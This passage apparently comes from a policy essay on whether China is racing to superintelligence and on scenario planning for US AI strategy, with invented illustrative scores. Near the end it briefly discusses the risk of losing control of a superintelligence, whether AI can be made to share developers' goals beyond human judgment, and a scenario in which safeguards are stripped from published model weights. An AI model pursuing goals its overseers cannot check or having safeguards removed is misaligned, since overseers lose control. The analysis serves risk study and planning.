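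A rough calculation shows why China could sensibly favour adoption over racing. Suppose an all-out race would raise its chance of reaching superintelligence first from 2 to 12 per cent. Racing is then worthwhile only if finishing first instead of second is worth more than ten times the benefits China would give up by neglecting adoption. China might lose little by finishing second if it could copy an American superintelligence within seven months, but if it could never catch up, the same increase in its chances could justify an enormous effort.

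The Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* quotes the writer Dan Wang, who expects second place to be tolerable. He thinks Chinese laboratories could probably follow closely if American ones achieved superintelligence, and he doubts that the United States could keep a monopoly on it any more than it could on the atomic bomb.

Astral Codex Ten argues that Chinese leaders would be less relaxed about a gap of one or two years if they believed in recursive self-improvement. On this view, China's restraint depends on their doubts about it, which new evidence could quickly overturn.

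### What could make Beijing change course

A clear American breakthrough would be the most obvious trigger for Beijing to start racing to superintelligence. Evidence that built up gradually might also be enough, especially if Chinese laboratories saw their own models speeding up research. Z.ai's work on self-training could therefore influence Beijing even if it produced no important model.

More chips would make racing more attractive to China by improving its chance of winning. Racing would also become more attractive if American laboratories blocked distillation and kept their best models private, because China would gain less from letting others go first. But China might still decide that it had too few chips to race.

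Liu (2026), in *Xi Jinping has made China's hard-tech rise core to his policy*, argues that American efforts to contain China helped turn it from a fast follower into a country at the frontier. Containment has clearly strengthened the case for China to make its own chips. It is less certain that containment will also persuade Beijing to seek superintelligence, since a country can want independence from American suppliers without wanting to beat American laboratories.

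### Can talk of a race start one?

Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the idea that China is racing for lasting dominance through superintelligence a "dangerous fiction". In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he writes that the story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". The story is dangerous because American officials who believe it could make it come true by pushing Beijing into racing.

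Samm Sacks, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, saw a small example of this in Shanghai in 2025, just after the Trump administration published an AI plan whose first line declared a race for "global dominance". According to Transformer, a Chinese participant at a meeting there said that the plan made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety measures. Astral Codex Ten suggests that Chinese advocates of caution would find it easier to make their case if the United States visibly took safety seriously.

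The claim that China is racing to superintelligence has some basis. In 2017 the Chinese government announced that it wanted China to be a world leader in AI by 2030, and American defence and technology circles reacted at once. That goal was much broader than AGI, but it was ambitious.

Americans have been talking about an AI race with China since 2017, yet by Ó hÉigeartaigh's own account China is still not racing to AGI. This is a tension in his argument, because it suggests that talk alone has had a limited effect so far. He could reply that Washington began to build its policy around AGI only after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, and that Beijing may take years to respond.

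The effect of speeches is also hard to separate from the effect of the actions that accompany them, such as export controls, which hurt Chinese companies by cutting their supply of chips. If the rhetoric provokes Beijing, American officials could lower the risk just by speaking more carefully. If the export controls provoke it, they would have to give up controls they value. If the progress of American AI is enough to start a race, neither change would prevent one.

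### Could China be racing in secret?

A hidden programme is possible despite the lack of public evidence. Huawei's chip output in 2026 is probably large enough to supply one, and Gul reports that Meituan, the food-delivery company, trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips. A hidden programme might therefore not need to buy chips from Nvidia in ways that would raise suspicion. A company that already runs large data centres could host it, and outsiders would see the buildings but not know what the chips were doing. Amadori and colleagues cite a Reuters report that China has told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States because of security concerns. This could be a first step towards secrecy or an ordinary precaution against spying.

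A large project would still leave traces, because it would need several hundred megawatts of electricity, a steady supply of chips that would otherwise go to known customers, and hundreds of skilled researchers who might suddenly stop publishing.

Finding no traces of a secret Chinese programme is more reassuring if such traces would be easy to spot. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China has a secret programme, and a 60 per cent chance that outsiders would notice such a programme within a year. After a year without any sign of one, the analyst should lower the estimate to about 9 per cent. If outsiders had a 20 per cent chance of noticing it, the estimate should fall only to about 17 per cent.

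*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) warns that leaders who wrongly think they are in a close race may take reckless risks. It recommends spending heavily on intelligence about China's progress, partly because Western observers have overestimated it before. Some claims about Chinese progress are also self-serving. Transformer recounts a report that Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch.

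### Signs that would settle the matter

The best signs are actions that would be costly or pointless for a government interested mainly in adoption.

| What to watch | If China is racing | If adoption still comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Very large computing clusters | One laboratory gets most of the chips for training | Many companies use them, mostly to serve customers |
| Training runs | The state directs a run bigger than any company could afford | Companies choose and pay for their own |
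| Foreign chips | Beijing lets its best laboratories buy all they can | Beijing limits imports to help Chinese chipmakers |
| Official targets | A date for general AI, or an amount of training compute | Targets for how widely people and companies use AI |
| Researchers | The government moves leading teams into one project | They stay with competing companies |
| Publication | Several leading laboratories go silent at about the same time | Individual companies close their models to protect revenue |

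None of these signs would be conclusive by itself. A state training run might be for weather forecasting or biology, and Beijing might buy foreign chips because its own factories were behind schedule. But if a single laboratory received pooled chips, leading researchers and a deadline for general AI, that would be very hard to explain unless China were racing to superintelligence.

The next government work report, due in March 2027, will provide an early and easily checked sign. The five-year plan included general AI but the 2026 work report did not, so if the 2027 report lists it among the year's tasks, that would mean Beijing had become more impatient. Leaving it out would be little evidence for or against a secret programme, since officials would have no reason to announce one.

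## Choosing a policy without knowing which future is coming

Officials who can't tell which of the eight worlds is coming can still use scenario planning to consider how each policy would do in several of them.

### From nuclear war to oil to AI

In the 1950s Herman Kahn was an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked mainly for the US Air Force. He wrote imaginary accounts of how a nuclear war might start and unfold. No two nuclear powers had ever fought such a war, so records of past wars were little help. Kahn wanted officials to think through decisions they would rather have avoided.

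The oil company Shell took up scenario planning around 1970. Its planners, led by Pierre Wack, described a future in which oil-producing countries held back supply and the price jumped. After Arab producers cut supply in October 1973, the price roughly quadrupled within months. Shell's managers had already discussed what they would do. This is weak evidence that scenario planning usually works, because it is a single success and much of the story comes from Wack himself.

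Scenario planners ask what to do if something happens, whereas forecasters estimate how likely it is, and others can later check how good the forecasts were. Planners may include an unlikely future because it would be disastrous, so scenarios can be useful even if none of them comes true.

RAND now runs exercises of this kind about AI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series in which participants face an invented crisis for American security or the economy, and someone playing the National Security Advisor leads the discussion. Each crisis is also meant as a signpost, an event that would suggest the world was heading toward a particular AI future.

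### The procedure

Sullivan and Feldman combine scenarios with a little forecasting. They recommend five steps:

1. Choose a base case, the world that seems most likely.
2. Test each major policy in it.
3. Look for ways to prevent or soften the worst outcomes in the worlds where the United States is most exposed, such as World One, even if those worlds are unlikely.
4. Hedge, by working out which policies do well in several worlds, which ones the government could reverse, and which would do damage if the base case is wrong.
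5. Track signals that a different world is becoming more likely, and adjust.

One proposal is for the National Security Council to test policies against all eight scenarios and keep a plan ready for each. Intelligence agencies would watch the pace of AI progress, the speed of copying and changes in Chinese investment.

Sullivan's own habits fit the first step. In Cognitive Revolution's *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*, he called himself boring for concentrating so much on the base case. Officials who have picked a base case may stop thinking about other scenarios, and steps three and four are meant to prevent that.

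Sullivan and Feldman also name strengths they expect to matter in most worlds: compute and energy, robotics and manufacturing, basic research, skilled people, risk management, adoption abroad and close alliances. The list is sensible but covers so much of AI policy that it gives little help in deciding how to spend a limited budget. The procedure is more useful for measures that would be excellent in one world and harmful in another.

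### An invented example

Suppose officials are choosing between three policies. The scores below are invented to illustrate the method. A higher score is better for the United States.

| Policy | World One | World Two | World Three | World Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret crash programme | 8 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Steady investment with tight controls | 6 | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Resilience and diffusion first | 1 | 6 | 8 | 7 |

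The crash programme does best if China is racing and copying is hard, but does poorly in the other scenarios. Resilience and diffusion do best if copying is easy, but would leave the United States badly placed in World One.

To compare the policies, officials can multiply each policy's score in each world by the probability of that world and add up the results. An official who gives World One a 70 per cent chance and each of the other three 10 per cent would score the crash programme at 0.7 × 8 + 0.1 × 3 + 0.1 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 6.4. Two colleagues who assign different probabilities would prefer different policies.

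| Policy | 70% World One, 10% each of the others | All four equally likely | 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, in order | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret crash programme | **6.4** | 4.0 | 3.1 | 5 |
| Steady investment with tight controls | 6.1 | **6.25** | 6.1 | **3** |
| Resilience and diffusion first | 2.8 | 5.5 | **6.5** | 7 |

All three officials agree on how well each policy would work in each world and disagree only about which world is coming. Sullivan and Feldman want to expose this kind of hidden disagreement.

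The last column doesn't depend on probabilities. Regret is how far a policy's score falls below the best score available in the same world. In World Three, steady investment scores 5 and the best policy, resilience, scores 8, so steady investment has a regret of 3. Its regret is 2 in World One, 0 in World Two and 1 in World Four. The statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951 that someone who can't put odds on the future might choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest. In this table, that policy is steady investment, with a largest regret of 3.

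Steady investment is also robust in that it never scores below 5, while the crash programme can score 2 and resilience 1. It is the best policy in only one of the four worlds, but its score is within 0.4 points of the highest under all three sets of beliefs.

If policies can be mixed and their scores mix in proportion, moving an eighth of the effort from steady investment to resilience as a hedge would lower the largest regret slightly, from 3 to about 2.6. Moving more than that would raise it again, because the country would be too exposed in World One.

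The four columns also leave out futures in which AI levels off, where a secret crash programme would probably waste a lot of money. Suppose the crash programme scores 2 in those futures and steady investment scores 6. Then even the official who favours the crash programme should switch to steady investment if there is more than about a 7 per cent chance that superintelligence is out of reach.

### Policies that can be undone

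A reversible policy is valuable because officials may learn more later. Suppose the government starts with steady investment, finds out within a year which world it is in, and can then switch to the best policy, losing one point if it does. With a 70 per cent chance of World One, this plan scores 7.0, compared with 6.4 for starting the crash programme and staying with it. The advantage disappears if switching late loses more than 1.75 points, as it might if one year decides the race.

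The comparison also assumes that the crash programme can't be undone. If the government could abandon it just as easily, starting with it would score 7.6 and be the better choice. Whether waiting is sensible therefore depends on what would remain after a cancellation. Washington could close its own programme in a day, but it couldn't make Beijing close a programme begun in response.

Other AI policies are only partly reversible. The US government can stop chip sales to China at any time, but it can't recall chips already sold. It can lift a ban just as quickly, though Chinese customers may have moved to Huawei by then. A company that publishes a model's weights can't take them back.

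RAND has built strategies around keeping choices open. *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) compares six possible American strategies and ends with "no-regret steps" that could begin any of them. None of the three policies in the example meets that standard, since each has some regret in at least one future. Smaller measures, such as emergency plans or better tests for dangerous models, are more likely to meet it because they can accompany almost any strategy.

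A later RAND paper proposes a strategy called "Freedom of Action". Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises it as spending money now to preserve options. The government would learn to monitor compute at home and abroad, develop technology to verify agreements that don't exist yet and prepare "break-glass" plans for crises. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks this will be expensive. He compares current American policy to spending everything on a faster engine and nothing on brakes.

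#### Acting on signals

Tracking signals helps only if officials know what would change their minds. In the example, the crash programme is best when World One is more than about 65 per cent likely, resilience is best below about 12 per cent, and steady investment is best in between. These thresholds assume that the remaining probability is split equally among the other three worlds.

With these thresholds, officials don't need to agree on the exact chance of World One. An official who puts it at 30 per cent should choose the same policy as one who puts it at 50 per cent.

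One misleading report could do a lot of damage. Suppose officials give World One a 40 per cent chance, then receive intelligence that would be three times as likely in World One as in the other worlds. The chance rises to 67 per cent, just enough to justify the crash programme. If the report is wrong, they could start the programme for no reason. Because the programme is irreversible, it would be wise to ask for stronger evidence first.

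### When the policy changes the future

Washington's choice of policy could change the probabilities, which we have so far treated as fixed. A secret crash programme could persuade Beijing to race, turning World Two into World One or World Four into World Three.

Suppose the official who is 70 per cent sure of World One believes that the programme would have this effect half the time. The probabilities of the four worlds become 75, 5, 15 and 5 per cent. The crash programme's score then rises from 6.4 to 6.7, even though provoking China should not count in its favour.

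The mistake is that the scores measure only how well a policy suits each world. The crash programme scores 8 in World One and 3 in World Two because it suits World One better, not because the United States would prefer that world. Such scores are good enough for comparing policies within one world, but if a policy can change which world arrives, they must also reflect how good each world would be for the United States.

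One way to correct them is to subtract the same amount from every score in the two worlds where China races. This doesn't change any policy's regret, and it can change the policies' ranking only if they affect China. If a Chinese race lowers the US score by 7 points, the crash programme scores 0.8 when it doesn't provoke China and 0.4 when it does. Steady investment scores 0.5, so it is the better policy if the crash programme would provoke China.

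Seven points is a large penalty on this scale, and the crash programme would stay ahead with any penalty below 6. Someone who expects a race to lead to war might still think 7 is too low. Tight export controls could also provoke Beijing, which would reduce the advantage of steady investment.

The effect is fairly small because this official was already 80 per cent sure that China was racing, which left few cases in which the programme could provoke it to race. The people most tempted by a crash programme usually hold a similar belief, so they leave much of the programme's danger out of their estimates.

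RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that an all-out race is dangerous for the United States if countries expect the winner to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They propose making the AI industry more resilient and trying to deter conflict, drawing on what stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. In the podcast RAND's *AGI Rideout* (2026), Frelinger adds that countries behave unpredictably when they act on expectations about the future, because they can misunderstand each other in so many ways.

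Sullivan and Feldman accept that American policy can change the odds, but their procedure has no step for recalculating them after choosing a policy. Game theory is better suited to that because it treats both countries' choices together. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the competition this way. Adding risks that build up over time to the model, such as misuse or AI that pursues the wrong goals, can lead the two countries to cooperate to stop the technology from spreading.

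### What lies between two answers

Allowing only two answers to each question leaves out the cases in the middle. Chinese models have been about seven months behind US models on average, and Sullivan and Feldman don't say whether that counts as easy or hard catch-up. Two analysts with the same data could disagree about whether World One or World Three applies, and recommend opposite policies.

They reply that officials can treat the answers as probabilities. If catch-up is somewhat hard, officials might put half the probability on World One and half on World Three. The crash programme and steady investment would then tie at 5.5.

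That reply works for uncertainty between the extremes, but not for a future that falls between them. A one-year lag is different from an even chance of a three-month or a five-year lag. One year might give defenders enough time to repair their networks but be too short to justify a crash programme, so a policy that did fairly badly at both extremes could do very well. The best solution is to give important middle cases their own columns, although each added column makes the table harder to use.

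### Probabilities that nobody can check

Superintelligence will arrive once or not at all, so nobody can test a claim that World One has a 70 per cent chance. An official who already wants a crash programme can also choose a probability that favours it.

Officials can partly protect themselves against poor forecasts by asking forecasters smaller questions that will be settled soon, such as whether a Chinese laboratory will match Mythos Preview by June 2027. Forecasters who are usually right about such questions deserve more attention, though success with short-term forecasts doesn't guarantee success with long-term ones. Sullivan and Feldman want officials to state their assumptions and revise them. They don't claim that their own probabilities will be accurate.

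Savage's rule avoids the problem of probabilities by using regret, but adding a policy that the rule rejects can change which of the other policies it recommends. Suppose someone proposes a fourth policy, a huge sabotage campaign that would score 12 in World One and 0 in the other worlds. Its largest regret would be 8, so the rule would reject it. But its score in World One would raise the largest regret of steady investment to 6, while that of the crash programme would stay at 5, so the rule would now recommend the crash programme. Anyone who decides which policies to include in the table can therefore influence the result.

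### Success for whom?

The scores also depend on what officials want. Sullivan and Feldman count both global benefits, such as better public health, and a continuing American advantage over China.

Suppose steady investment's score of 8 in World Two includes 3 points for keeping China behind. An official who cared only about the welfare of people everywhere would remove those points, leaving 5. Resilience and diffusion, with a score of 6, would then be the better policy, even though nobody's forecast of how AI would develop had changed.

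RAND's *The Strategist's Dilemma* treats this as a conflict between what the philosopher Thomas Nagel called agent-neutral and agent-relative reasons. Everyone has an agent-neutral reason to prevent suffering, while a president also has agent-relative duties to Americans that come with the job. Nagel thought that both kinds of reasons were legitimate and that no argument could resolve the tension between them. Officials could at least score policies separately for the United States and for the world, so that they would notice when a gain for the United States came at the expense of everyone else.

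An advantage over China may not be worth much to Americans. *Artificial Intelligence in Competition*, from Georgetown University's CSET, argues that winning the AI race does not guarantee any economic, social or military benefit. A government also needs a "theory of victory", an account of how better AI would lead to something it wants, such as profit or success in war. In the example, anyone who gives the crash programme an 8 in World One should be able to answer Gwern's question about what the winner does next.

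### No question about control

None of the three questions is about whether anyone could control a superintelligence. Sullivan and Feldman treat loss of control as a danger to manage within each world, and they give it a lot of attention in World One. But a planner who uses only their eight worlds could rate the crash programme highly without considering whether anyone could control the resulting system.

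Including the risk of losing control can reverse the result even in the world that suits the crash programme best. Suppose World One is certain, and the chance of losing control is 15 per cent under the crash programme and 5 per cent under steady investment. The original scores of 8 for the crash programme and 6 for steady investment now apply only if nobody loses control. Steady investment is then the better policy if losing control scores below −11. Human extinction would score much lower than that on a scale where the best result is 8.

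Supporters of a crash programme can challenge the 5 per cent, because it has to include the chance that a less careful China would overtake a slower United States. If the risk of disaster were the same under both policies, the crash programme would keep its advantage in World One however bad the disaster was. The important number is therefore the extra risk from hurrying, which nobody knows.

Sullivan and Feldman would wait until superintelligence is clearly within reach before asking whether it will be beneficial or dangerous. That may be too late, because a crash programme would have to begin years before anyone was sure it was within reach. The programme's supporters would therefore make their most important decision before asking this question. An official who already gives World One a 70 per cent chance must think superintelligence is probably within reach, and should ask the question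 now.

Sullivan has put more weight on safety since the essay appeared. According to The Harvard Crimson, he said at the October 2026 forum that "perhaps the most important race of them all" was to avoid a race to the bottom, in which neither country is willing to take the steps needed for safety. He also rejected Senator Ted Cruz's view that if there are killer robots, they should be American.

RAND's Freedom of Action paper gives control a more central place. Three of the five uncertainties Clark lists are whether humans and advanced AI can coexist at all, how soon AI's dangers will outweigh its benefits, and whether countries can restrain themselves.

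If coexistence is impossible, much more drastic policies come into consideration. One is a verified global halt. Another is for the United States to stop its own frontier development and, if necessary, destroy foreign programmes. The last resort is to build scattered, self-sufficient settlements where some people could survive. Sullivan and Feldman discuss a restraint agreement but nothing like the second or third option.

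### Five scenarios from Europe

*The future of AI*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), presents five scenarios, each with two endings. It arranges them by whether AI progresses quickly or gradually and whether one developer dominates or several compete.

To produce its scenarios, CFG cut an initial list of 25 factors to nine and framed each as a yes-or-no question. One was whether developers know how to reliably make AI share their goals even when humans can no longer judge its work. The answers can be combined in 512 ways. CFG removed the combinations it thought inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest into about ten stories, and revised them with the help of 20 outside experts.

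| CFG scenario | What happens | Closest of the eight worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | AI reaches technical limits and settles into narrower uses | Six or Eight |
| Big AI | A few companies sell capable AI agents that still need human oversight, while China lacks hardware | Five or Six |
| Diplomacy | A major AI incident slows development | No close match |
| Arms Race | AI automates research, the American lead is small and there is no treaty | Between One and Three |
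| Take-off | Automated research leads to superintelligence | One to Four |

The matches are approximate. Diplomacy is the weakest match because Sullivan and Feldman treat an agreement as a policy that governments might choose within a world, while CFG treats a binding agreement among at least 20 countries and regions as one of the nine facts that distinguish one future from another.

CFG also gives clearer definitions. It counts the American lead over China as narrow if it is less than a year, so a seven-month lag would qualify. However, it left out futures in which powerful open-weight models cause no large-scale misuse. It did this to keep the number of scenarios manageable and the set useful for policy, not because it thought those futures unlikely. Testing a policy of publishing models against this set could therefore make the policy look more dangerous than it is.

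The two schemes differ on whether countries would race without the prospect of an intelligence explosion. CFG rejected an arms race as unrealistic unless AI had automated AI research, because governments would otherwise have too little reason to make AI a national security priority. In Sullivan and Feldman's Worlds Five and Seven, China races even though there is no superintelligence. The schemes differ partly because CFG defines a race more narrowly, as one in which both governments start large projects to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

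CFG considered estimating each scenario's probability but decided against it so that readers would take every scenario seriously. Without those estimates, it is harder to choose a base case, but officials could still use the scenarios to look for policies that would turn out much worse than the alternatives in at least one of them.

CFG had assumed that an arms race would lead to open conflict. Some outside experts thought that governments might act more cautiously and settle into a long period of division, so CFG wrote an ending for each possibility. A government could also use outside experts to check whether its own worst case is the only plausible outcome.

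Decentralised Mayhem, one of the endings to Plateau, is a useful test for the three invented policies. In it, an American company publishes the weights of a powerful model in late 2027. Within months, a group of researchers removes its safeguards without making it less capable, and criminals use it to automate attacks on shops, transport companies and local governments. Neither a secret crash programme nor controls on chip sales to China would do anything to prevent this, but better defences would help whether or not China was racing.
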